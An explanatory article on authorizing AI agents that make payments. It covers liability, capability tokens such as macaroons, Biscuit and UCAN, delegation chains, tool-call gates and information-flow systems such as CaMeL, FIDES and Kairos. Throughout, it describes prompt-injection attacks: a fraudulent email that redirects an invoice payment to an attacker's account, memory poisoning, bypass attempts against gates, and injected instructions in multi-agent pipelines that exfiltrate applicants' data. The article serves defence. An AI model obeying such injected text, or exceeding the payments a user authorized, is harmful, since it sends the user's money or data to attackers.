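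In the logic of Lampson and colleagues, the contract makes "K speaks for the customer" an agreed premise, whether or not it is true. The contract can't override the law, and the Wells Fargo section applies only "subject to applicable law or regulation". US federal rules cap the loss from unauthorized electronic transfers on consumer accounts, but not business accounts. The cap is $50 if the consumer reports the problem quickly. But the rules generally don't treat a transfer as unauthorized if it was made by someone the consumer had given the login to. Whether software counts as "someone" here is unsettled. A white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warns that the protection may not cover an agent's errors, according to a summary in Evotek's *When AI Shopping Bots Go Rogue*.

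PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney wants AI providers to bear the loss instead when their software exceeds its instructions. The panel also noted that shoppers' grounds for disputing a purchase depend on whether they paid by credit or debit card. Attorneys quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect lawsuits, and PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) says regulators are reportedly examining the banks' terms.

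Sources also disagree about whether the law needs to change. GLEIF (2026), the foundation behind a global system of company identifiers, argues that existing law can allocate liability but that a practical way to prove delegated authority is missing. GLEIF has an interest in that answer because it deals in identity. Wagman sees a gap in the rules. In one example, an agent with a $5,000 budget books a family holiday with nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend. The user authorized every payment, every merchant delivered what the agent ordered, and no rule determines who should pay. Better proof of delegation wouldn't help, because nobody disputes that the user delegated the task. It would help in the invoice fraud if the record showed that the company had authorized payments only to account A.

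Earlier payment scams suggest that a contract won't settle the dispute. Digital Transactions (2026) compares it with the fights over Zelle, a US payment service, and over scams in which victims authorize the payment themselves. Public pressure in those cases changed assumptions about what banks owe their customers. Britain went furthest. Since October 2024, it has required banks to reimburse many such victims, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. Those rules assume that the fraudster deceived a person.

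Wagman proposes allocating losses in advance, for example to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. The card industry did something similar when it made the party that hadn't adopted chip technology pay for certain counterfeit fraud. In the invoice case, several parties could have taken inexpensive precautions. The company could have restricted payments to accounts in its supplier records, the bank could have compared the payee's name with the account holder's, and the agent's provider could have made the agent stop and ask when bank details changed. The rule would have to specify which precautions each party is responsible for, and a company that hadn't restricted its payments would have a weak claim against the bank or the provider.

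## Limiting what a signed permission allows

In most systems, a payment service identifies the company's agent, looks up what that agent may do, and carries out any request within those rights. The request contains only names and numbers, such as "480 euros to account B", and the service does not check who chose them. Hardy's compiler overwrote the billing records in a system that worked the same way, so he wanted each request to carry a capability for the object it names.

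### Passing the permission along with the name

Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* explains the idea with two Unix commands that both copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the user's shell gives cp two file names, and cp opens the files itself. Since the user could name any of their files, cp needs access to all of them. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens the two files and passes the open files to cat. On today's systems cat also runs with access to all the user's files, but it needs only those two for this job.

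An agent's payment tool usually resembles cp because it accepts any account number as text. The company could make it more like cat by storing a permission next to each supplier's name in its records, which would allow payments from the company's funds to that supplier's account only. The agent would then pay an invoice by choosing one of these permissions and filling in an amount. The fraudulent email can supply the number of account B, but not a permission to send the company's money there.

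An access control list stores permissions with the object, as when a file has a list of who may read it, while a capability system stores them with the program. The two also differ in how a program refers to an object. Under an access control list, the program uses a name, and the right to the object is recorded elsewhere. An attacker can therefore give a deputy the name of an object the attacker has no right to use, and the deputy can act on it using its own right. With a capability, the reference is itself the right, so nobody can ask a deputy to act on an object without handing over the permission for it. *Capability Myths Demolished*, by Miller, Yee and Shapiro, discusses this difference. Textbooks often treat the two systems as equivalent views of one table, with a row for each program and a column for each object, but the paper calls this equivalence a myth because the table leaves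 out how programs refer to objects.

"Capability Myths Demolished" compares ambient authority to a door that opens automatically for anyone it recognizes as authorized. With keys, Hardy's compiler could have used its own key for its records and the user's key for the debugging output. The attack would have failed because the user had no key to the billing file. But the compiler would still have had to use each key only for its intended purpose, since a program that tries every key until one works is easy to confuse again. Similarly, an email might persuade an agent with permissions for 40 suppliers to pay the wrong one, though the money would still go to a known supplier.

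Access lists also tend to be coarse. Because an administrator has to keep them up to date, they usually name user accounts, so every program the bookkeeper starts has all her rights. A company can instead give a capability to a single running program, such as the one handling today's invoices.

Sharing is awkward with access lists too. The Decentralized Identity Foundation points out that if only a file's owner can change its list, people who can't reach the owner may lend each other their logins. Its *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* describes a similar workaround with agents, in which someone pastes their own access token into an agent's prompt. The logs then can't reliably separate the agent's actions from the person's, and the company can't revoke the agent's access without also revoking the person's.

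### Revocation and confinement

The owner of a capability can give someone access that can later be revoked by handing out access to a forwarder instead. Redell described this method in 1974, and Miller and colleagues use it to answer critics who argued that capabilities can't be revoked. If Alice wants to give Bob temporary access to Carol, she creates a small program that passes messages on to Carol, gives Bob access to that program, and keeps the ability to turn it off. When she does, Bob loses access, and so does anyone he shared it with. A gateway between an agent and a bank can do the same job, provided the agent has no other route to the bank.

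Another objection is that programs can pass capabilities to each other without limit. In 1984 Boebert described an attack in which a program with low clearance writes one of its capabilities into memory that a program with high clearance can read. The second program then uses that capability to leak secrets to programs with low clearance. Miller and colleagues reply that most capability systems keep capabilities separate from ordinary data, so reading the memory would not yield a usable one. In those systems, a program can pass a capability only to programs it already has access to.

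That reply doesn't apply to signed tokens, because they are ordinary data. Miller and colleagues accept that Boebert's argument holds for systems that can't tell capabilities from data. They rate signed certificates above access lists for preventing confused deputies, but below capabilities protected by an operating system, and they note that anyone holding a certificate can give copies to others. A manipulated agent could email its token to the attacker. The runtime should therefore keep the tokens and show the model only labels such as "supplier 12".

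### How a macaroon works

A macaroon is a token that its holder can restrict further without contacting the service that issued it. Security engineers call this attenuation. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, built it from HMAC, a common type of message authentication code. Suppose the payment service has a secret key K:

1. The service chooses an identifier, id, and computes the tag t₀ = HMAC(K, id). Together, id and t₀ permit any payment from the company's account.
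2. The company's supplier software adds the restriction c₁, "payee = account A", and computes t₁ = HMAC(t₀, c₁).
3. It adds c₂, "amount ≤ 480 euros", and computes t₂ = HMAC(t₁, c₂).
4. It gives the agent's runtime id, c₁, c₂ and t₂, but not t₀ or t₁.

When the runtime presents the macaroon, the payment service recomputes each tag in order, starting from K, and compares the last one with t₂. Then it checks the requested payment against both restrictions, which it doesn't need to have seen before.

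The runtime can narrow the permission by adding c₃, "before 10:05", and computing t₃ = HMAC(t₂, c₃). It can't remove c₂, because the macaroon would then have to end in t₁, which the runtime doesn't have and can't feasibly compute from t₂. It also can't raise the limit in c₂ to 4,800 euros, because the new tag must be computed with t₁ as the key. Adding "amount ≤ 4,800 euros" at the end wouldn't raise the limit, because the payment must satisfy every restriction.

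All of this depends on keeping the earlier tags away from the agent. If the supplier software leaves id and t₀ in a file that the agent's tools can read, an attacker can use the unrestricted permission.

A macaroon also permits anything it doesn't explicitly forbid. Birgisson and colleagues give the example of a read-only storage service that later adds a delete operation. Old tokens that don't restrict which operations are allowed might then permit deletion, so the researchers recommend that the service reject old tokens for the new operation. For the same reason, a payment permission should include "operation = pay" from the start.

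A restriction can also require proof from someone else, such as the bookkeeper's approval from her phone. To add this kind of restriction, the supplier software picks a random key r and puts two encrypted copies of it in the macaroon. The phone can decrypt the first copy, which comes with the payment details to approve. The second copy is encrypted with the current tag, so the payment service can decrypt it after recomputing that tag. If the bookkeeper approves, her phone uses r to make a second macaroon, which the agent submits with the first. The agent never learns r, so it can't fake her approval.

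### Biscuit and UCAN

Checking a macaroon requires the secret key K, so the design doesn't suit a company whose permissions many outside services need to check. Biscuit uses public-key signatures instead, so anyone with the issuer's public key can check a token. The issuer signs a first block containing the basic rights and a new public key, and sends the matching private key with the token. To narrow the token, the holder adds a block containing restrictions and another new public key, signs it with the private key that came with the token, and passes the token on with only the newest private key. The recipient can add blocks but can't remove earlier ones.

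An added block can also claim rights, such as the right to pay account B. By default, Biscuit verifiers ignore these claims when they apply their own rules, so the holder can't gain rights this way.

UCAN uses a chain of certificates. Each one names an issuer, a receiver, the owner of the resource, a permitted command and conditions on its arguments. The receiver of one certificate must be the issuer of the next, and the chain must lead back to the owner. The final receiver signs the command, so a thief who copies the chain can't use it without that receiver's private key. Biscuits and macaroons work for anyone who has a copy, unless a restriction ties them to a key.

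The conditions need careful wording. In one of UCAN's examples, a policy allows an email if *any* recipient has an address at example.com, so a message to both bob@example.com and an outsider is valid. If a developer used "any" in a policy meant to allow payments only to account A, the agent could add account B to a batch that also pays A. To prevent this, the condition has to apply to *all* payees. UCAN also warns against the command "/", which covers every command on the resource.

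None of these designs makes revocation easy. Biscuit leaves it to an external system, and UCAN favors short expiry times, with revocation as a last resort. As Zelenka notes in the main UCAN specification, a receiver can pass authority on without alerting whoever granted it, so the company may not know whose access to revoke.

### How much the agent could lose

Before issuing a permission, the company should calculate the most that an attacker could take with it. For repeated payments, this is the maximum amount per payment times the number of payments per day times the number of days. A permission for up to 500 euros, three times a day for 30 days, exposes 500 × 3 × 30 = 45,000 euros, though each payment may be too small for anyone to check.

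| Permission | Most that could go to account B | Most that could go to account A | What the payment service must remember |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 500 euros per payment for 30 days, any payee | No fixed limit | No fixed limit | Nothing |
| The same, but at most three payments a day | 45,000 euros | 45,000 euros | The number of payments each day |
| The same, but only to account A | 0 | 45,000 euros | The number of payments each day |
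| 480 euros to account A, once | 0 | 480 euros | Whether someone has used it |

Restricting the permission to a fixed payee stops the invoice fraud, while lowering the limits only reduces how much money can be stolen. The single-use permission allows only the payment the bookkeeper wanted.

The service can check the payee, the amount and the expiry from the token alone. To enforce a daily limit or single use, it must also keep a record, as it does with nonces. It must key that record to the original identifier. If it counted payments by final tag instead, the agent could add a harmless restriction to a macaroon, get a new tag and start a new count. Two data centers with separate counts would double the exposure to 90,000 euros.

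The word "day" also needs a definition. A permission that lasts exactly 30 days from noon covers parts of 31 calendar days. If the daily payment count resets at midnight, the permission allows 93 payments, or 46,500 euros.

### Passing permissions from agent to agent

An agent often hands parts of a task to other agents. Miller and Shapiro distinguish a program's permission, which covers what it may do directly, from its authority, which also includes what it can cause through other programs. An agent that only reads mail has no permission to pay anyone. But if a payment agent acts on its messages, anyone who can email the mail agent may be able to cause a payment.

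OAuth's token exchange, a common standard for acting on someone's behalf, can record the earlier parties in a chain. But Asor (2026), in *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains*, points out that this record is only informational and doesn't make each permission narrower than the last. Asor's proposal, a September 2026 draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, would have the service that receives the final request make these checks:

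1. Every token in the chain has a valid signature, and a trusted key signed the first one.
2. Each later token contains a hash of its parent, so nobody can attach it to a broader token.
3. The chain is no longer than the first token allows.
4. Each token grants no more than its parent. A child that leaves out one of its parent's limits fails this check.
5. No token has expired, and none outlasts its parent.
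6. The sender has the private key that matches the last token.
7. No token is on the service's copy of the revocation list.
8. The last token permits the requested action.

These steps don't specify which key must sign the later tokens. An implementer should require the key named in the parent token. Otherwise, someone who copied a token could sign a child of it with their own key and use the child. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026), another draft, also requires the verifier to check every link rather than only the last.

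Suppose the bookkeeper's phone starts a chain that ends with a payment to account A:

| Link | Permission granted | What a valid chain shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper's phone to main agent | Up to 500 euros per payment, to accounts in the supplier records | The phone's key granted these limits to the main agent's key | Whether she understood the limits |
| Main agent to invoice agent | Up to 480 euros, to account A | The main agent's key passed on a narrower permission | Whether an invoice or a stranger's email led to that choice |
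| Invoice agent to payment agent | The same, until 10:05 | The invoice agent's key passed it on without widening it | Whether the company owes the money |

If the email deceived the main agent into delegating a payment to account B, the service would refuse it because account B isn't in the supplier records. If the bookkeeper had allowed any payee, the delegation would have passed every check. Asor correctly writes that prompt injection can't make a child use authority its parent lacked, but in that case the parent would have had the authority to pay account B.

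Issuing a narrower token doesn't cancel the original, so the main agent can still use the broader one. It can also delegate to ten agents at once. Each agent's spending limit may be within the original limit while their total exceeds it, so the service has to count all their payments against the original grant.

### What existing frameworks and standards lack

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, looked for these protections in existing systems. They assumed that an attacker controls everything the model writes, and listed eight requirements:

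- a chain leading back to a human's grant
- permissions that can only narrow
- credentials tied to one program
- short lifetimes
- automatic key replacement
- prompt revocation
- complete records
- decisions made outside the model

Three popular frameworks for building agents (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) met none of these requirements by default. The researchers ran LangGraph with a scripted agent and inspected the code of the other two. None of the three is presented as an authorization system, so developers have to add the protections themselves. The authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol, as revised in July 2026, fully provided short-lived tokens and partly covered five other requirements. They didn't require complete records or require permissions to narrow when passed from one agent to another.

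Dantuluri and Sundi also compared nine standards and token designs. Macaroons and Biscuit allow a token's permissions to be narrowed, and other standards tie credentials to a program or replace keys, but none covers all eight requirements. They found no standard way to issue a short-lived token at each handoff that is narrower than the last, tied to the receiving agent and checked outside the model. Asor's draft combines much of this, but it isn't a standard yet.

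Even existing protections are often missing. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live Model Context Protocol servers in which over 40% offered tools without authentication. All 119 tested servers that used OAuth had at least one flaw in how they implemented it.

The researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product in this area. To fill the gap, they built a broker that checks each tool call against the agent's token in about 2.6 microseconds. In 2,000 simulated scenarios, a compromised agent with an ordinary shared token could perform all 8,100 possible actions, while one under the broker could perform an average of 1.5. That was also the average size of the tasks the agents had received. The result therefore shows that the broker enforces its limits, but not that anyone can set such narrow limits for real work. The broker also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens, as any working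 signature check would. The tests didn't include a live model.

Dantuluri and Sundi report that the broker blocked a confused deputy attack. This worked only because the attacker wanted something outside the token's limits.

### An experiment with four agents

*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tested which part of such a defense stops an attack. Its system passed each task from a supervisor to a researcher, then to a validator that approved or rejected it, and then to an executor that could change a database of 1,000 email records. The researcher and validator used the model Gemma 4 31B, and the supervisor was ordinary software. The study ran each of 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, three times under each condition.

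The executor required a MAC-protected approval token valid for one task and one use. It also checked the proposed action and the data involved against a policy, without relying on the validator's assessment.

The researchers tested an attack they call memory poisoning, in which they replaced the validator with a routine that held the secret key for making tokens and approved everything. The executor carried out every unsafe task when both protections were off. Turning both on blocked all the unsafe tasks and still let the executor complete every safe one. The validator's review failed in every trial because the researchers had replaced it, so its failure rate doesn't measure how easily a model is fooled.

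They then ran all 60 tasks once with each combination of protections:

| Protection | Unsafe tasks carried out, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| None | 24 |
| Token only | 24 |
| Policy check only | 0 |
| Both | 0 |

The policy check provided all the protection because the attacker could produce valid tokens. Safin and colleagues write that a signature "authorizes provenance, not permission". The token could still help against an attacker who doesn't have the key, but they didn't test that.

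In the first test, the policy copied the safe and unsafe labels that the researchers also used to score the results, so it was bound to be right. They then repeated the attacks with a handwritten list of allowed actions and data, and again no unsafe task got through. The second test is better evidence, although the same group wrote both the list and the tasks. A real company would have to write its rules without knowing which requests will be attacks.

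The other attack hid a fake approval in a document that the researcher agent retrieved. It never led to an unsafe action, even with both protections off. Instead, it caused the validator to block 49.1% of the legitimate tasks. Adding a model to remove fake approvals before they reached the validator cut this to 7.4%. The validator then approved 3 of 72 unsafe tasks, but the executor's protections stopped all three. The fake approvals were blatant, and the validator might have accepted subtler ones more often.

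### Where narrow permissions stop helping

An agent can do harm without exceeding its permission. Even if the permission is single-use and limited to account A, an attacker might get the company to pay before the supplier has delivered anything. An attacker similarly got Leong's file assistant to delete files in the one directory where it was allowed to delete them.

A manipulated component can also request a permission that is narrow but wrong. If the runtime waits until the model proposes a payment and then requests a permission for exactly that payment, using the model's details, it receives a single-use permission for 480 euros to account B. The software that issues permissions therefore has to take the account number from the supplier records, which the agent must not be able to change. Otherwise, an attacker could use the email to make the agent update the supplier's account number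 first.

Often nobody knows the right limits when the work starts. If the bookkeeper asks the agent to "pay this month's invoices", she may not know which suppliers have sent one or for how much. A permission issued then has to be fairly broad, but if it is issued after the agent has read the inbox, its limits may depend on what a stranger wrote there.

For invoices, the company can split the job. The agent first gets permission only to read the inbox and list the invoices. Ordinary software then compares each invoice with the supplier records and the company's orders. It issues a single-use permission for each match, and the bookkeeper handles the rest.

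A request such as "organize the sales team's trip to Lisbon" is harder to divide up, because there may be no list of approved hotels or expected prices. The company could start with a tight permission and have the agent ask for more when it needs to. Dantuluri and Sundi describe a similar system called Progent, which can narrow permissions automatically but needs the user's approval to widen them. If the first permission is too tight, the extra requests could lead to approval fatigue.

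## Checking each command and the source of its arguments before it runs

If a company can't set narrow limits in advance, it can still check each payment after the agent fills in the payee and amount. Ordinary software can then compare account B with the supplier records before any money moves.

Giving the agent a payment tool only allows it to request payments. Most agent software also checks the format of a call, for example that the amount is a number. A payment to account B passes both tests, because the agent has the tool and B is a correctly formatted account number. A separate check is needed to decide whether this particular payment is allowed. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, found that three popular software packages left that check to the developer.

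### What the frameworks leave to the developer

In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic, an independent researcher, audited the public source code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. The first two are general frameworks for building agents, and Stripe's toolkit connects agents to its payment service. None of the packages had a default step that checks the values in each tool call against a policy and refuses the call if the check fails.

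LangChain finds the tool by name, usually checks the arguments' format, and runs the tool. Developers can attach functions that observe the call, but these don't reliably stop it, and there is no human approval step unless the developer adds one. LlamaIndex checks that a tool with the requested name exists and then passes it the model's values. Stripe's toolkit lets developers choose which actions to expose, and the company's access key can limit them further. Within those limits, the toolkit forwards whatever amount and customer the model supplies. The audit didn't cover Stripe's remote server, which may do more.

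Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the problem by giving LangChain a prepared tool call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain executed it against a mock backend. The frameworks' documented design makes the developer responsible for authorization, so the audit doesn't report this as a vulnerability. The audit covers only the versions available in June. Developers can test a later version by proposing a payment to an account the company has never used and checking whether anything blocks it.

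How much this matters depends partly on the model. In a companion test, attackers presented a forbidden call as a necessary part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models attempted the call in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for 15 flagship models. A company that processes thousands of invoices will be tempted to use a cheaper model.

### How ScopeGate checks a call

Mellafe Zuvic's own remedy, ScopeGate, is a small program that runs between the model and the tools and uses no language model itself. It takes each call through these steps:

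1. Refuse the call if the tool isn't on the operator's list.
2. Refuse it if a restricted argument, such as the payee's account, has a value that the operator hasn't approved.
3. For payments, refuse it unless the amount is a finite number between zero and a set ceiling.
4. For tools that need one, refuse it if there is no idempotency key, an identifier that lets a payment service recognize a repeated request.
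5. Allow the call only if it has passed every step, and treat any error as a refusal.

Account B fails at step 2.

Mellafe Zuvic tried 48 fixed ways of getting an unauthorized call past these steps, such as invisible characters, look-alike letters and values of the wrong type. None worked on the final version, but the tests had exposed a bug in an earlier one, which checked amounts by refusing any greater than the ceiling. The special value NaN ("not a number") is not greater than anything, so it passed. The final version requires the amount to lie inside the allowed range.

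In a second test, the language model GLM-5.2 acted as the attacker for 40 rounds and received the reason for each refusal. It made 29 unauthorized attempts, and ScopeGate refused them all. Nine other attempts were malformed, and two were legitimate calls that ScopeGate allowed. ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls in a separate test.

Checking whether a value is on a list takes only a few lines of code, so the zeros are roughly as expected. Mellafe Zuvic says they don't prove a bypass is impossible. The tests also used lists that were correct by construction, whereas a real company has to keep its own lists correct.

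A payments team would need to add checks to the published procedure. ScopeGate compares each argument only with that argument's list, so it would let 480 euros owed to one supplier go to any other supplier on the list. It limits each payment but not the daily total. It confirms only that an idempotency key is present, so the payment service has to reject reused keys.

### Keeping the policy away from the model

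ScopeGate's lists protect the company only if attackers can't influence them. Mellafe Zuvic therefore requires that no part of the policy come from a model's output, even indirectly. This applies when someone first writes the policy, when a session starts, and whenever the software refreshes its lists. So the list of approved accounts needs the same protection from the agent as the supplier records do.

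The rule excludes having a model write the policy for each task, which would be convenient. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) tested an adaptation of Progent that did this and could also update its rules from tool results. The researchers, most of them at Amazon, built 90 cases in which an attacker tampers with the user's own task instead of giving the agent a new one. Attacks succeeded 15.4% of the time with the adapted Progent and 17.0% with no defense.

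They attribute this mainly to harmful calls that used tools the task needed, rather than to attackers rewriting the rules. These calls changed only a value, such as an amount, that the agent had to look up while working. A policy written from the request alone often had nothing to compare that value with. The invoice fraud is an attack of this kind.

### How CaMeL tracks where values come from

A list of approved accounts suits a company that knows its suppliers. If there is no list, software can record where each value came from and refuse to use values from some sources for some purposes. Security engineers call this information-flow control. In the invoice example, account A comes from the company's supplier records and account B comes from a stranger's email.

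Filtering out suspicious emails is less dependable. Zhang and colleagues tested a defense that detects and removes injected text. With the defense in place, attacks that told the agent what outcome to pursue succeeded 2.4% of the time, while attacks that misstated a fact, as the email about account B does, succeeded 12.1% of the time.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, tracks origins and also separates planning from reading. It builds on Simon Willison's idea of using two models, so that the one that decides what to do never reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, and Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works. Suppose the bookkeeper writes "Pay the paper supplier's October invoice". The planning model sees only her request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program such as this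 one:

```
emails  = search_inbox("paper supplier October invoice")
details = quarantined_model("Find the amount and account", emails)
pay(details.amount, details.account)
```

The rest happens outside the planning model:

1. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It searches the inbox and stores the emails without showing them to the planning model.
2. The interpreter passes the emails to the quarantined model, which has no tools. The fraudulent email deceives this model, which returns 480 euros and account B.
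3. The interpreter stores both values with labels that record their sources and who may read them. Anything computed from them inherits those labels.
4. Before making the payment, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. If the payee has to come from the supplier records or the bookkeeper's request, it refuses account B.

Separating the two models stops the email from adding actions. The email can't make the agent forward the mailbox, for example, because the program has no such step. But the separation doesn't protect the account number, which the program takes from the email, so only the policy check in step 4 stops the fraud.

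*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports tests of CaMeL with and without that check. Without it, 138 of 141 injections in one category of tests succeeded with the model MiMo-v2.5. With it, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

The invoice amount also comes from an email, so a policy that required a trusted source for every argument would block nearly all emailed invoices. The company could instead accept an emailed amount if it matches a purchase order. The planning model also has to write the whole program before it sees any data, which makes tasks hard when the next step depends on what a document contains.

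### FIDES and hidden variables

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that lets the model plan one step at a time. When a tool returns untrusted text, the software stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. The model can also open the variable, but its later decisions then count as untrusted.

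Labels combine in a fixed way. Anything made from trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. For confidentiality, the people who may read a combination of x and y are

readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

If the bookkeeper and her manager may read an invoice, and the manager and an auditor may read a contract, only the manager may read a summary of both.

FIDES can also restrict the quarantined model's output to yes or no. The planning model could use this to check whether an email mentions new bank details and, if the answer is yes, stop to consult the bookkeeper. An attacker can still make the answer wrong, but can't put new instructions in it.

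The outcome again depends on the policy. In Costa and colleagues' tests, the rule for sending money required that the decision to pay be trusted, but did not check the labels on the arguments. Under that rule, FIDES would pay account B if the account number stayed in its variable. The paper also describes a stricter rule for messages, which requires the recipient to be trusted but not the text. A similar rule for payments would stop the fraud.

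### Kairos and delayed decisions

CaMeL and FIDES replace the software around the model and control only the tools that software offers. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, October 2026) proposes running an unmodified agent inside a small virtual machine and checking the file changes and network requests that leave it. If the agent writes a script that sends a payment, the payment request crosses the same boundary as a tool call.

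Kairos blocks any action that a rule forbids. It allows any other action if the values that determine what it does, such as a recipient or a command, match values from trusted sources and the destination is allowed to receive the data. It holds the rest for review. Because Kairos can't trace a value through the model, it compares text, ignoring spaces and capitalization. Of accounts A and B, only A matches the supplier records.

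While Kairos holds an action, the agent continues with a copy of its files or a stand-in reply, and its next steps may reveal the action's purpose. In the paper's example, a programming agent reads an online guide with an instruction to install a script that runs whenever someone saves a version of the code. The installation could be legitimate, so Kairos holds it. When the script later runs and tries to send out a private key, Kairos blocks the transfer, and the reviewer discards the script.

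The reviewer, who can be a person or a language model, decides only on the actions that Kairos holds and can't override a rule. A model reviewing the payment to account B would read the bookkeeper's request and the email, and the email might mislead it. The operator could block such payments by adding a rule against paying accounts outside the supplier records.

### Account B under each method

The table covers the case where the email has deceived whichever model reads it and the agent takes the account number from the email. The last column shows what happens if the supplier has really changed banks and says so by email.

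| Method | Payment to account B | Payment after a genuine change |
|---|---|---|
| List of tools and a format check | Goes through | Goes through |
| ScopeGate with a list of supplier accounts | Refused, since B isn't on the list | Refused until someone updates the list |
| CaMeL without a policy on arguments | Goes through | Goes through |
| CaMeL, with payees only from the supplier records | Refused, since B's label names an email | Refused until someone updates the records |
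| FIDES with the payment rule from its tests | Goes through if the number stays in its variable | Goes through on the same condition |
| FIDES with a rule that the payee must be trusted | Refused, since B is untrusted | Refused until someone updates the records |
| Kairos without a rule on payees | Held for the reviewer | Held for the reviewer |

A true email and a false one have the same origin, so labeling emails by origin can't distinguish them. Refusing both is reasonable if the software tells the bookkeeper why. She can then call the supplier and update the records, and the payment will pass the check.

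### Attack success and completed tasks

Most of these systems have been tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and messaging software. The table gives the main results, with the undefended agent's figure first in each pair.

| System | Tested by | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES, GPT-4o | Costa and colleagues | 152 → 0 | 84.3% → 50.0% |
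| CaMeL, GPT-4.1 | Hempel and colleagues | 47.0% → 0.2% | 82.7% → 38.0% |
| Kairos, GPT-4.1 | Hempel and colleagues | 47.0% → 2.7% | 82.7% → 85.1% |
| CaMeL, five models, task-tampering cases | Zhang and colleagues | 17.0% → 1.3% | 95.3% → 13.3% |

The completion rates for FIDES are averages over AgentDojo's four groups of tasks. The benchmark counted three successful attacks against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues reviewed them and found that none had succeeded. In one, FIDES had blocked the call, but the benchmark counted the attack as successful because it checked only that the agent requested the call. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 60.8% of tasks.

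*The LLMbda Calculus* reports that CaMeL's own evaluation counted two successful injections. One was a false alarm, in which the agent had only quoted hotel reviews. In the other, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a document that the attacker had changed.

Hempel and colleagues also tested a strict version of Kairos that refused every action it would normally hold for review. It was about as secure as the normal version but completed only 42.7% of tasks. CaMeL and FIDES completed similar shares despite their very different designs, which suggests that most of the loss in completed tasks comes from refusing to act on untrusted data. The normal version completes more tasks because the reviewer approves the harmless actions it holds.

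An attacker can also try to persuade the reviewer itself. When another model repeatedly rewrote the injections to get past Kairos, 8.8% succeeded, compared with 52.4% against an undefended agent. The Kairos results need some caution because its developers ran the tests and ran each configuration only once. The benchmark's tools are also simulated, so an adapter passed their calls to Kairos, and the virtual machine was not used.

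Zhang and colleagues are independent of all three systems. In their test cases, the agent had to find many of its values in documents, and CaMeL completed few tasks even with no attacker present. They wrote the policies and adapted CaMeL themselves, so another implementation might do better. They didn't test FIDES or Kairos.

CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less when the models are stronger. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested groups of cooperating agents, each running CaMeL, on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. Completion fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers ran CaMeL without a policy on arguments, so these figures don't include any further drop such a policy might cause. One of the researchers also helped design CaMeL.

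### Attacks that get around the labels

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent gives instructions to another. They hid an instruction in a database of job applicants and asked a main agent to send a colleague a summary of the applicants. A database agent returned text containing the hidden instruction, and the main agent handled it as untrusted data. But the main agent then put the summary in its message to a third agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request. The third agent's planning model read the hidden instruction and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

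To fix this, Peters-Gill and colleagues send instructions and data separately and keep the labels on the data. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the fix.

*The LLMbda Calculus* describes a case in which a user asked an agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a loop that could call any tool the file named, so an attacker who controlled the file could control the agent. This happened in two trials with the policy check turned off.

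Labels can also disappear in storage. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may save to memory a rule from an untrusted document and later read it back as trusted guidance. The software must therefore save the label along with the text.

Commands are also harder to check when a tool can do almost anything. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL's approach to a command-line agent and tested it with five models on 200 combinations of attack and task. It found no statistically significant reduction in successful attacks, though the researchers limit this conclusion to their own adaptation. Still, it is harder to write a policy for a shell command, which may contain a whole program, than for a payment tool, where the policy can name the payee argument. Kairos avoids part of this problem by checking what leaves the machine, as long as the agent can't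 send anything out by a route that bypasses the check.

### When the task depends on an untrusted source

Zhang and colleagues classify text as an injection if it tries to influence a decision that its source has no right to make. In one of their cases, a buyer cites an invented policy in their evidence to raise a refund from $899.99 to $1,074.99. The user has said that the order record determines the refund, so an agent can recognize that the buyer has no right to set the amount. But if the user had asked only for the buyer's stated reason, the agent would be correct to report that reason even if it were false.

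Similarly, if the bookkeeper tells the agent to pay the bill in a particular file, she lets the file determine who gets paid. CaMeL's designers exclude this case from the attacks they try to stop, and the adaptive attacks that still succeeded against Kairos exploited similar requests. *The LLMbda Calculus* found the same remaining weakness in four independent systems. A shopping agent that has to rely on a seller's description of a product faces much the same problem.

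The labels can also be wrong. A company might mark all internal email as trusted, as in an example from Chang and colleagues. Emails from a criminal who had taken over an employee's mailbox would then be trusted too. A narrower policy would trust only the supplier records for account numbers, and no email.

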